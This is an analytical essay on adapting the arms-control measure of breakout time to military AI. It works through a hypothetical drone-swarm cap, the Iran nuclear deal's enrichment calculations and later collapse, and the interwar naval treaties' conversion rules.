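# Breakout time as a measure of latent military AI capability

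## What is breakout time, and why apply it to military AI?

Breakout time is the time a state would need, after deciding to do so, to go from its permitted capabilities to a defined forbidden one. The term comes from nuclear arms control. A country with a civilian enrichment industry can have no bomb, break no rule and still be close to having the material for one. The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme aimed to keep Iran at least twelve months away from having that material.

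Military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) pose a similar problem. A state can fully comply with a ban on fielded AI weapons and still be weeks away from having them, because it already has most of what it would need: trained models, computer chips, engineers, and in some cases the vehicles that would carry the weapons. An agreement could limit only the weapons that armed forces hold, or it could also limit how quickly a state could produce them. The second option requires a way to measure that speed, and breakout time is the obvious candidate.

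For now the question concerns agreements that states have yet to write. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, found no binding standards for the design, validation or deployment of military AI. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, report that major powers still resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. A treaty against all military AI is unlikely. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare it to late nineteenth-century states agreeing to forgo industrialisation. They think limits on particular uses are more promising, since states of that period did restrain some industrial products, such as exploding bullets. One such limit is a domain cap, an agreed limit on AI capability in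 one named military field. It would apply to narrow military AI, meaning systems built or adapted for one military task, such as recognising targets, steering drones or finding software flaws.

### A cap on drone swarms

In a hypothetical case, two rival states, Maren and Toska, agree to cap autonomous drone swarms. Neither may give its forces a group of more than twenty armed drones that selects and attacks targets without a human operator. Maren's factories make a million small civilian drones a year for photography, surveying and crop spraying. Its software firms sell programs that keep dozens of drones in formation, and several Maren companies train image-recognition models. Toska imports its drones and has few AI engineers.

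A deployed system is one that a state has given to its forces, ready for use. Neither country has deployed a swarm, so an inspector who visits every barracks in both will find nothing to report. A state's latent capability is what it could build from the models, chips, data, people and equipment it already has, whether or not it has built it. Suppose Maren could field its first illegal swarm eight weeks after deciding to, and Toska could do so after two years. Those are their breakout times, and the difference has no effect under the treaty as written.

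Both figures are made up, but they show what anyone estimating a real one must first decide. The starting point is whatever the treaty permits. If Maren's army may keep remotely piloted armed drones, much of the work is already done. The end point matters even more. Maren might need ten days to fly one swarm once in front of a general, but a year to field fifty swarms with trained crews, spare parts and software that copes with radio jamming. The estimate also depends on when the count begins. Counting from Maren's decision gives the whole interval, but Toska learns of the decision later. Toska therefore has only the response window, the time in which the other side can still detect a breakout and act on it usefully. That window is shorter than eight weeks by however long Maren works unnoticed.

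Published evidence makes a short breakout time plausible but doesn't give an exact figure. Choussat (2026) judges that most of the technology for small drones that pick and chase their own targets already exists, citing fist-sized airframes and human-tracking software on drones now at the front. Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned that open-source AI and light onboard processors could turn photography drones into lethal autonomous weapons. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that lethal autonomy may sometimes be just a setting on a remotely operated weapon. If Maren's army already flew such weapons, its breakout time would be little more than the time it takes to change the setting on each aircraft.

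It is less certain that the swarm would then work. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe modern AI as brittle: a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and a weapon that passed its trials in temperate Europe may perform worse in the tropics, in ways its owners find hard to detect. A cautious army would want months of trials before relying on the swarm, but a desperate one might not. Maren's breakout time therefore depends partly on how much failure its generals will tolerate, which no inspector can measure.

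More basically, Scharre and Lamberth point out that the abilities of an AI system are hard to see from outside, and a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one. Inspectors with access to the software could tell them apart, but only on the day of the visit. If the permitted and forbidden versions differ only in their code, a state can install the forbidden one as soon as the inspectors leave, far more easily than it could build missiles or enrichment plants. Unless states can overcome this, Scharre and Lamberth regard even intrusive inspection as a weak way of verifying a cap. Because such a state could break the cap with one software update, even an accurate count of its deployed systems would give Toska very little assurance.

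### Models, fine-tuning and copies

The update takes little computing because of how engineers make AI models. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input, such as a camera image, to produce an output, such as the label "lorry". In training, a computer works through many examples and adjusts the numbers slightly each time, until the outputs are mostly right. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in thirty days.

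A base model is a trained general-purpose model that serves as the starting point for adaptation, and fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. If Maren's engineers have a base model that learned to see from hundreds of millions of ordinary photographs, they don't have to teach it what a wheel or a shadow is. They need labelled pictures of military vehicles and far less computing. If the job takes 10^21 FLOP, a single chip of the same kind finishes it in under twelve days. Wan and colleagues observe that an owner can re-task a model built for logistics or surveillance for targeting, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the gap between civilian and military applications of modern AI "unusually small".

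This is a problem for compute thresholds, one of the more natural ways to write a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes restricting AI training by FLOP thresholds and tracking chips to check compliance. A threshold set between the two jobs above would catch the thirty-day run on a thousand chips but miss the twelve-day run on one chip. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) makes the general point that if someone can make a model dangerous by fine-tuning it, a regime has to treat even a small amount of compute as dangerous. With narrow military AI, fine-tuning will often be enough.

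All this work produces a file. A model with seventy billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A recognition model with thirty million parameters takes up 60 megabytes, about as much as a minute of high-definition video. Training is expensive, but copying the file costs next to nothing, whether Maren wants one copy or a hundred thousand. With enriched uranium, by contrast, the second bomb's worth takes as much enrichment as the first.

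Some developers keep their model weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can copy and adapt, and a later treaty cannot undo the release. Russell holds that once someone has adapted the software of commercial drones for killing, it will inevitably spread around the world.

Toska can therefore download the same open-weight model as Maren on the same day, but it will still lack the drones, explosive charges and crews. For a swarm, most of the breakout time probably lies in hardware, trials and unit training, and little of it in the AI. A cap on AI for cyberattack would work less well, because a system that finds software flaws needs no hardware beyond the chips it runs on, and the time to produce one may consist almost entirely of fine-tuning and testing.

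### The term in AI research

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit mainly concerned with catastrophe, including human extinction, from AI that surpasses human abilities. In the glossary of their May 2025 research agenda, they define breakout time as the "time it would take a country to develop dangerous AI capabilities" or to carry out certain AI activities, probably in breach of an agreement or of monitoring.

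Barnett and Scher used the term in asking how to halt frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, everywhere and for as long as safety requires. They wanted to know how long a state such as China or North Korea would need to make advanced AI chips in secret, and how long a state would need to build a covert data centre. They also use the term for a standoff in which rival powers hold each other back by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. The standoff is stable only if each side can detect and respond to dangerous development faster than the other can break out, so they suggest lengthening breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip plants, and perhaps by deleting the strongest models.

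Breakout time appears in the agenda, which lists about 400 research questions, mainly as a subject for research, including how long it is for various activities, how to lengthen it, and how long it needs to be. The glossary entry is looser than a treaty would need. Two governments could not both check whether a capability is "dangerous" without first agreeing on what that means, and the entry omits the starting position, although Barnett and Scher do ask elsewhere for breakout times "given various initial conditions". Later writers have kept to the same subject. *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 proposal, would build a pause in frontier AI around the measure, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long such a pause leaves each of two powers to respond to a secret advance by the other.

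Breakout time works differently for a single weapon than for frontier AI. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which rivals can monitor. Barnett and Scher expect early warning to become very difficult if a little further training of existing models is enough, and that may well already be the case for drone swarm software. But Maren and Toska can define exactly what they have forbidden. Scharre and Lamberth count such clear lines among the conditions for successful arms control, and a ban on "more than twenty armed drones without an operator" is much clearer than a ban on "dangerous AI".

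No known published work estimates a breakout time for a single military field or proposes a limit on it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record and sorted them into four problem areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Caps on particular weapons are not a separate category. This is weak evidence of a gap, because Hatz excluded works that argue for extending existing agreements or law to specific applications such as AI-enabled weapons. Estimates for drones or cyber operations may exist in literature the review did not cover or in a defence ministry's classified files.

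Kallenborn, who writes on autonomous weapons, gives a reason to doubt that breakout time is worth calculating for them. He argues that verifying compliance by monitoring production makes sense for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons because they require specialised material, equipment and skills. A simple autonomous weapon requires basic programming, and hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. He would rather examine drones during and after combat and punish violations then. If the ingredients are as common as he thinks, nearly every state's breakout time for a simple autonomous weapon is already close to zero, and a treaty could do little to lengthen it. His argument applies less to large coordinated swarms, which require factories and trained units as well as code.

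The evidence for judging the idea has to come from work done for other purposes. Nuclear practice offers an example in the 2015 Iran agreement, whose supporters and critics argued over its breakout time in months. Research on AI verification gives some idea of what inspectors could check, though much of it concerns chips and large training runs. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the two fields plausibly share the problem of verifying nationwide inventories of dual-use items, but states are likely to accept less costly verification for AI while they give its security a low priority. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that minimal checks could be ready in months and more robust ones in a few years if a national government made them a priority, but warns that better algorithms or training spread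 across many sites could make the task much harder. The remaining evidence is the record of how long armed forces have taken to bring civilian AI into service, which is the closest thing so far to measured breakout times for military AI.

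## How did the Iran nuclear deal reach twelve months, and what did the number leave out?

Diplomats could give Iran's breakout time in months because the work needed to enrich uranium can be calculated. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that keeps a chain reaction going. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while a weapon needs about 90%. To raise the share, a plant turns the uranium into uranium hexafluoride gas and feeds it through centrifuges, cylinders that spin so fast that the heavier uranium-238 gathers near the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so engineers link many in cascades.

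The calculation also needs an end point. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, calls the amount of material needed for one weapon a significant quantity. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

### How much work one weapon takes

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). A plant has one stream of uranium going in, the feed, and two coming out, the enriched product and the depleted waste, or tails. The work is

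SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and increases as the mixture gets purer in either one, so the total rises as the plant does more sorting.

A plant that makes 28 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails needs about six tonnes of feed and 5,360 SWU. If it leaves 0.4%, it needs eight tonnes of feed but only 4,730 SWU. Analysts of Iran's programme usually use a round figure of 5,000 SWU.

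The same formula gives the work already spent at each stage along the way, here with tails at 0.3%:

| Enrichment | Uranium that holds 25 kg of uranium-235 | Work already done (SWU) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 3,516 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 3.67% | 681 kg | 3,170 | 59% |
| 20% | 125 kg | 4,790 | 89% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,220 | 97% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 5,360 | 100% |

Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%. Enrichment removes uranium-238, and by 20% the plant has removed nearly all that it ever will. For every 25 kg of uranium-235, it started with three and a half tonnes of uranium and has 125 kg left. A base model is in a similar position, with fine-tuning as the short last step.

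### Dividing by the centrifuges

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran agreed in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union, limited each input to the breakout calculation. According to *Understanding the JCPOA*, a guide by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supported the deal, Iran then had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed, about 10,200 of them enriching. For ten years, the deal allowed Iran to enrich with no more than 5,060, all IR-1s, its oldest and least reliable model. For fifteen years, Iran could not enrich above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of enriched uranium.

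An IR-1 does roughly one SWU a year, so the permitted machines could do about 5,060 a year. At that rate, 5,000 SWU would take 0.99 of a year, or just under twelve months.

Running more centrifuges shortens the time in proportion. A stock of partly enriched uranium shortens it further, because Iran could start from there. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, worked out several cases during the talks in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. The first two rows below are for the 7.5 to 8 tonnes of gas enriched to 3.5% that Iran held at the time, and the third is for 500 kg.

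| IR-1 centrifuges running | Starting from natural uranium | Starting with the 3.5% stock |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | about 3 months | 4–6 weeks |
| 9,000 | 6–7 months | 3 months |
| 6,500 | about 9 months | 7–8 months |

Cutting the centrifuges from 9,000 to 6,500 would have added less than three months to the breakout time if Iran had kept its large uranium stock. The stock mattered as much as the centrifuges, so the deal reduced it from tonnes to 300 kg, including any uranium that Iran converted to powder. That much gas contains about 200 kg of uranium and 940 SWU of enrichment work already done, which would save Iran about two months. Dividing the remaining work by the centrifuges' capacity therefore gives ten months instead of twelve. Rearranging the cascades and replacing broken centrifuges might account for the other two months, but the US government did not publish its full calculation.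 Heinonen, whose own estimates were shorter, asked what parameters it had used.

The 3.67% ceiling also contributed a good deal to the twelve months. If Iran had held its 300 kg of gas at 20%, it would have had about 40 kg of uranium-235, more than one weapon's worth, and 5,060 IR-1s could have enriched enough of it for a significant quantity in about six weeks. Iran was near that position in 2013. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts its stock of 20% gas then at about 200 kg, nearly enough for a bomb, with more than 10,000 IR-1s running. Estimates of its breakout time were two to three months. An interim agreement that November required Iran to stop enriching to 20% and to dilute or convert its existing 20% stock. This should have lengthened the breakout time, but US officials still quoted two to three months in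 2015.

Iran had also installed about a thousand IR-2m centrifuges, a newer model with three to five times the output of an IR-1. Together they could add as much output as the whole permitted fleet. The deal required Iran to store them under IAEA seals, which reveal tampering, along with the other surplus machines and the pipes and pumps that had connected them. The twelve-month figure assumed that Iran would leave them in storage even while breaking the deal's limits on enrichment. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) estimated that Iran would probably reinstall them during a breakout, which would cut the time to seven months.

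### The disputed inputs

Iran and the United States disagreed about how much enrichment work an IR-1 centrifuge does in a year. Iran used 0.66 SWU, while the United States assumed 0.9 to 1.0. The breakout time is eighteen months with Iran's figure and twelve or thirteen with the American one, before any allowance for Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

*How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, by Heinonen and Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, argued for a third estimate of the IR-1's annual output. Iran's nuclear chief had said in 2014 that the machines in practice yielded less than 2 SWU. Heinonen and Henderson took him to be counting the weight of the gas instead of the uranium in it, which makes 1.3 SWU by the usual measure, and concluded that the real breakout time could be seven or eight months. Their arithmetic is right, since producing 5,000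 SWU at 1.3 per machine takes nine months and the 300 kg stock brings that under eight. But the 1.3 figure is weaker because it rests on a guess about what one official meant. IAEA data showed IR-1s occasionally reaching 1 SWU or slightly more, and Iran's own long-term plan later gave the figure as roughly 1. Washington's assumption was probably the best of the three, but it left little room for error. Heinonen and Henderson proposed capping Iran's total installed output at 5,000 SWU a year instead of counting machines.

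A second dispute was about how long breakout time would stay at twelve months. The Arms Control Association wrote in its guide that Iran's enrichment capacity would stay constant until the thirteenth year, because Iran would have to retire old machines as it brought in better ones. The full schedule was in a plan that the parties kept confidential, but the Associated Press obtained it in 2016 and the Institute for Science and International Security also saw a copy. The plan allowed capacity to grow in years eleven to thirteen, from that of 5,060 IR-1s to about 12,500 SWU a year. The institute estimated that breakout time would be four months by the end of that period, in early 2029. At 12,500 SWU a year, 5,000 SWU would take just under five months, and the permitted stock would cut most of a month from that, so the estimate is sound if Iran had been able to build the machines. Ernest Moniz,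 the US energy secretary, had told senators that Iran was unlikely to have advanced machines ready within ten years.

The plan's method for counting those machines had a flaw that rewarded Iran for improving their design. The permitted number fell as the output of each centrifuge rose, from 3,500 at 3.6 SWU to 2,500 at 5 SWU, which kept the total at about 12,500 SWU. Above 5 SWU the number stopped falling, so if Iran's engineers had raised the output of each machine to 6 SWU, they could have kept 2,500 of them and reached 15,000 SWU. A limit on the number of chips would have the same weakness if developers found ways to train with less computing.

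### What twelve months did not count

The figure covers only the time needed to produce enough enriched gas for one weapon. To make a bomb, Iran would still have had to convert the gas to powder and the powder to a metal core, assemble the explosives and other parts, and fit the result to a missile. The Arms Control Association reports that former US officials estimated these steps would take about a year, and that a leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020 allowed six months for the material and about two years for a bomb. People who took "two months to breakout" to mean "two months to a bomb" were therefore wrong by a year or more. A Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) essay, published before the deal and hostile to it, accused the Obama administration of benefiting from the confusion, because almost any agreement would look good if the alternative were a bomb in eight weeks.

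Breakout time covers only the production of bomb material, which is the part that outsiders can measure. Enrichment needs large plants with measurable inputs, and it is arguably the hardest step. The Arms Control Association concedes that the later steps are easier to hide and that progress in them is harder to quantify. Rivals who waited for evidence of a metal core would have to find a workshop, which is easier to hide than an enrichment plant. Leaving out the later steps makes the figure too short, but inspectors can check it, and for a state trying to prevent a bomb, an estimate that is too short is safer than one that is too long. It becomes dangerous if the state's leaders forget that it is too short.

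Critics from both camps also doubted that anyone would break out for a single weapon. The FPRI essay distinguishes the nominal breakout time, for one significant quantity, from an effective one that depends on how sure Iran wants to be of ending up with a usable bomb. With one weapon's worth, Iran would have to choose between testing its only bomb and putting an untested one on a missile. Two would be enough only if the first test worked, and North Korea's first attempts gave reason to doubt that it would. *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, from the Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, similarly calls a plan to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with one weapon "highly improbable". By the division above, 5,060 IR-1s would take almost three years to enrich enough for three weapons, but a state that had thrown out the inspectors would add machines in the meantime and finish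 sooner. Drone swarms raise the same difficulty, since Maren could fly one swarm long before it could rely on fifty.

The breakout calculation did not cover hidden plants. US intelligence agencies had judged since 2007 that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely do so at secret sites than at declared ones. Limits on declared centrifuges do not lengthen the time such a "sneak-out" would take. The negotiators therefore had the IAEA monitor the supply chain, covering centrifuge production for twenty years and uranium mines and mills for twenty-five, so that Iran would have to rebuild every stage in secret, from ore to gas to weapons-grade uranium. If inspectors suspected an undeclared site, a commission of the parties would ensure that they got access within 24 days.

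Inspectors might not have known where to look for a secret site. Heinonen lists several programmes that escaped early detection. Russia ran a centrifuge programme for years without detection, nobody spotted the Iraqi and Libyan programmes right away, and South Africa built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before the IAEA saw anything. Intelligence services did find Fordow, the enrichment plant that Iran had built inside a mountain, before Iran disclosed it. Monitoring could make cheating at secret sites harder, but nobody could convert that into months. The twelve-month figure therefore covered only enrichment at known sites, the route that both sides of the debate thought Iran less likely to take.

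Even on the declared route, the time to respond was much shorter than a year. In the Washington Institute's fact sheet, Heinonen treats breakout time as detection time plus action time. If Iran enriched openly, he expected the IAEA to notice within two weeks at worst and its board to act in another week or two. If Iran hid what it was doing, the agency would depend on swabs from the plant. Results would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and explanations at least another. That would leave three or four months to act. Iran could also creep out by letting its stock drift over the limit while blaming a breakdown or a late shipment. Heinonen saw signs of this under the interim agreement, when Iran's stock of 3.5% gas should have been below 7.5 tonnes but no IAEA report after the agreement showed it below that level.

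The FPRI essay also questions the value of the extra time. The United States or Israel could bomb the enrichment plants within a few weeks, so neither needed a year to mount an attack. The case for a long breakout time is that it leaves room for diplomacy. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, had argued that a short one would leave military force as the only available response. The essay replies that a government already racing for a bomb is unlikely to be talked out of it, and that the prospect of a quick attack might deter Iran better than the prospect of a year of negotiations. The disagreement is over whether pressure can work during a breakout. If it can, each added month is valuable. Otherwise, a longer breakout time is of little use, and inspections matter mainly for showing when to attack. The Arms Control Association reports that US intelligence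 thought Iran weighed costs and benefits in its nuclear decisions, which suggests pressure could work, though that assessment concerned an Iran that had not yet decided to build a bomb.

Lastly, breakout time measures a state's capacity, not its plans. Every country has a breakout time, and a government that badly wants a bomb can have a long one. The Arms Control Association therefore asked for a strategy on regional security and sanctions alongside the technical limits, since no limit could remove what Iranian scientists already knew. Supporters of the measure can answer that a government may change its plans quickly but needs years to build centrifuges. The years after the US withdrawal gave some evidence on both points.

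### From twelve months to the strikes of 2025

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, and in January 2019 the US director of national intelligence still put its breakout time at about twelve months. From May 2019 Iran breached the limits in steps, which it announced to the IAEA beforehand and offered to reverse in return for sanctions relief. By June 2020 it was enriching uranium to 4.5% with more than 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred advanced machines, and held 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium. Estimates of its breakout time then ranged from three to six months, largely because nobody outside Iran knew the output of the advanced machines well. That same month the US State Department reported that Iran was not engaged in the key activities needed to design a weapon.

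Breakout time fell by at least half in a year with no visible change in Iran's intentions. Anyone who treated it as a measure of danger would have been alarmed too early. But Iran kept the capacity it had gained and added to it.

By the next crisis, the number of IR-1s hardly mattered. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, in The Straits Times, reports an IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 13 June 2025. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is consistent with the IAEA's statement that it would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Enriching enough for each weapon would take only about 140 SWU more, which the original deal's 5,060 IR-1s could supply in ten days, not counting the time to rearrange the cascades. No other country had enriched uranium to that level without making nuclear weapons, and the United States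 and its European allies saw no civil justification for it.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in. Over twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to build a weapon. The IAEA, which until then had access to all of Iran's declared sites, said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. When the attacks began, there was no published evidence that Iran had decided to break out.

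The Arms Control Association had described this risk in 2020. The belief that a state must be stopped before it has one significant quantity can be used to justify a strike, which may then push the state towards a bomb as a deterrent. One war cannot show that a short breakout time causes attacks. Nobody bombed Iran's enrichment plants while the estimate stood at twelve months, but Iran was also keeping to an agreement then, and its rivals had inspectors' reports to reassure them. Israel and the United States might have found other grounds in 2025. The episode does show that governments will cite latent capability as sufficient reason for war, and published breakout times for drone swarms or cyber weapons would give them figures for the same argument.

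### A stockpile that nobody can check

The bombing also cut off the information analysts had used to calculate breakout time. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of a later IAEA report. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th but never got there, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its staff from Iran for their safety. Iran's president signed a law in July suspending cooperation. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on a way to resume inspections, but Iran took no steps to carry it out and formally ended the agreement in November.

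In late February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but the war has not ended. In mid-November US aircraft were still striking Iranian missile sites, and JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports Iranian attacks on Bahrain the same week. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

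The IAEA's latest position, set out in a confidential report of 13 November 2026, is that it cannot verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg, or of another 8,599.6 kg of uranium at lower enrichment. It "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The report does not accuse Iran of diversion, and Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in verification to advance towards a weapon. In March, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the agency believed a little over 200 kg of the 60% uranium remained in tunnels at Isfahan, with some more at Natanz. The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment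 plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran's current breakout time is very uncertain. The 200 kg of uranium in the tunnels would be enough for four weapons after further enrichment. If Iran can reach it and has 150 IR-2m centrifuges ready at an undeclared site, each with a capacity of 3 to 5 SWU a year, it could produce the first significant quantity in two to four months. If the centrifuges are wrecked or the tunnels are blocked, it could take far longer. The number of centrifuges is as uncertain as the state of the uranium, because the IAEA had already lost track of them when the deal collapsed after 2018, years before the bombing. Even Israel does not allege that Iran is enriching now. Asharq Al-Awsat's *طهران تشترط إدانة الهجمات لاستئناف التفتيش* reports that the Institute for Science and International Security has spotted fast construction at a fortified site inside a mountain at Behjatabad.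 The institute thinks the site may be for missiles but cannot exclude a nuclear purpose.

The inputs that made the 2015 figure credible (the uranium stock, its enrichment, and the number and type of centrifuges) all came from inspectors or from seals and cameras that they controlled. Without them, the breakout equation has no reliable inputs. A state can therefore make the measure unusable by shutting inspectors out, even if it enriches no more uranium, and its rivals must then decide whether to assume the worst. The strikes gave Iran a reason to shut inspectors out. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" on 19 November and saw no technical obstacle to inspections. Iran's deputy foreign minister has suggested that requests for access may be a way of assessing how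 well American weapons worked. On 29 November its nuclear chief said that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

The Western powers can fairly argue that Iran's safeguards obligations do not lapse because of a war, but Iran's suspicion is hard to dismiss as a pretext. Both rounds of strikes followed IAEA findings, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. The IAEA did not ask for either attack and says that nuclear sites should never be targets. But an enemy could also learn where the machines are and how many there are from any inspection thorough enough to support a breakout estimate. A state asked to open its drone factories or data centres on the same terms would have to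 trust that the other side wanted the information only to calculate breakout time.

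## Have other treaties limited the ability to convert permitted equipment into weapons?

Some treaties before the Iran deal also limited both what a state had and what it could soon build. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s restricted how much a state could prepare its merchant ships for conversion into warships. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted radars because they were the part of a forbidden missile defence that would take longest to build. None of these treaties set a breakout time in months. Japan evaded the naval rule, and the Soviet Union violated the radar restrictions.

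### The Washington Treaty's conversion rule

The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to stop a race in building battleships. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and aircraft carriers. The carrier limit was 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, and 81,000 tons for Japan. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), also limited when navies could replace ships. A navy could replace a battleship or carrier twenty years after its completion, but generally could not lay the new keel until seventeen years after that completion, which left about three years for construction. Each government had to tell the others when it laid a keel and how large the ship would be.

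States could avoid those three years by converting merchant ships into warships. A fast liner already has a large hull and powerful engines, and navies had armed liners in the First World War. Article XIV therefore barred states from preparing merchant ships in peacetime for "the installation of warlike armaments" in order to convert them. The only preparation it allowed was stiffening the decks to carry guns of up to six inches. States could still convert ships once a war had begun, but they would have to do nearly all the work after deciding to.

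Other articles limited other ways to build up naval power quickly. A battleship due for scrapping had to lose its guns and fire-control instruments within six months, and its owner had to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target within eighteen. A state at war could not seize warships that its own yards were building for a foreign navy. The United States, Britain and Japan also froze their fortifications, naval bases and repair facilities across much of the Pacific. A fleet cannot fight for long far from a base, so this article limited a necessary part of naval power that takes years to build.

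### Zuihō and Shōhō

Article XIV covered only merchant ships. A navy's own tankers, troopships and tenders came under Article XI, which exempted ships "not specifically built as fighting ships". The treaty also defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count against the quota.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 narrowed both gaps. In the text reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a carrier counts "whatever its displacement". A naval support ship was exempt from the limits only if its design speed was no more than twenty knots and it had no armour plate, no equipment for landing aircraft, and no more than four guns above three inches. If it could launch aircraft, it also had to operate no more than three to be exempt.

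Yokosuka Naval Arsenal laid down the submarine tender Tsurugisaki, later the carrier Shōhō, on 3 December 1934 and her sister ship Takasaki, later the carrier Zuihō, on 20 June 1935. The Washington and London treaties both bound Japan until the end of 1936, because the notice Japan gave in late December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty took two years to take effect. The Japanese government was still accounting for individual ships in 1936. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito told Washington that Japan would keep an old cruiser due for disposal that year, since Britain was keeping five of its own.

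According to Rickard (2008), in *Shoho (Happy Phoenix)*, the navy first planned the two tenders as fast oil tankers that it could easily convert into carriers, in an attempt to avoid the Washington limits. By the time work began, they had become submarine support ships that could still be converted. The treaties' definition of a carrier did not cover them, because both treaties described a vessel designed for the "specific and exclusive purpose" of carrying aircraft, and the tenders were also designed to support submarines.

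The London list of warlike features was harder to avoid. Navypedia's *Zuiho light aircraft carriers* lists the tenders with four 127 mm guns and three seaplanes, the most the list allowed, and a speed of 29 knots, nine above the limit. If that speed was already in the design in 1934, the tenders were not exempt and Japan should have counted them against one of its warship quotas. But Japan did not finish Tsurugisaki until January 1939, two years after the treaty had expired, so the other signatories never had a completed ship to test against the limit while it applied.

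| | Zuihō (ex-Takasaki) | Shōhō (ex-Tsurugisaki) |
|---|---|---|
| Keel laid | 20 June 1935 | 3 December 1934 |
| Treaties in force on that date | Washington and London | Washington and London |
| Launched | 19 June 1936 | 1 June 1935 |
| Entered service as a tender | never | 15 January 1939 |
| Conversion began | about January 1939 | November 1940 |
| Conversion finished | 27 December 1940 | 26 January 1942 |
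| Time taken to convert | just under two years | about fourteen months |

Some histories have Shōhō in commission by 30 November 1941, which would mean her conversion took about a year. Either way, it took longer than one would expect for a ship designed to be converted quickly. The yard had to build a hangar for thirty aircraft into the existing structure, fit two lifts and lay a flight deck over the superstructure. It also had to replace the diesel engines, which had proved unsuccessful, with steam turbines of a type made for destroyers. The pre-war planners had assumed that the ships' engines would work, so an estimate of Japan's breakout time based on their plans would have been too short.

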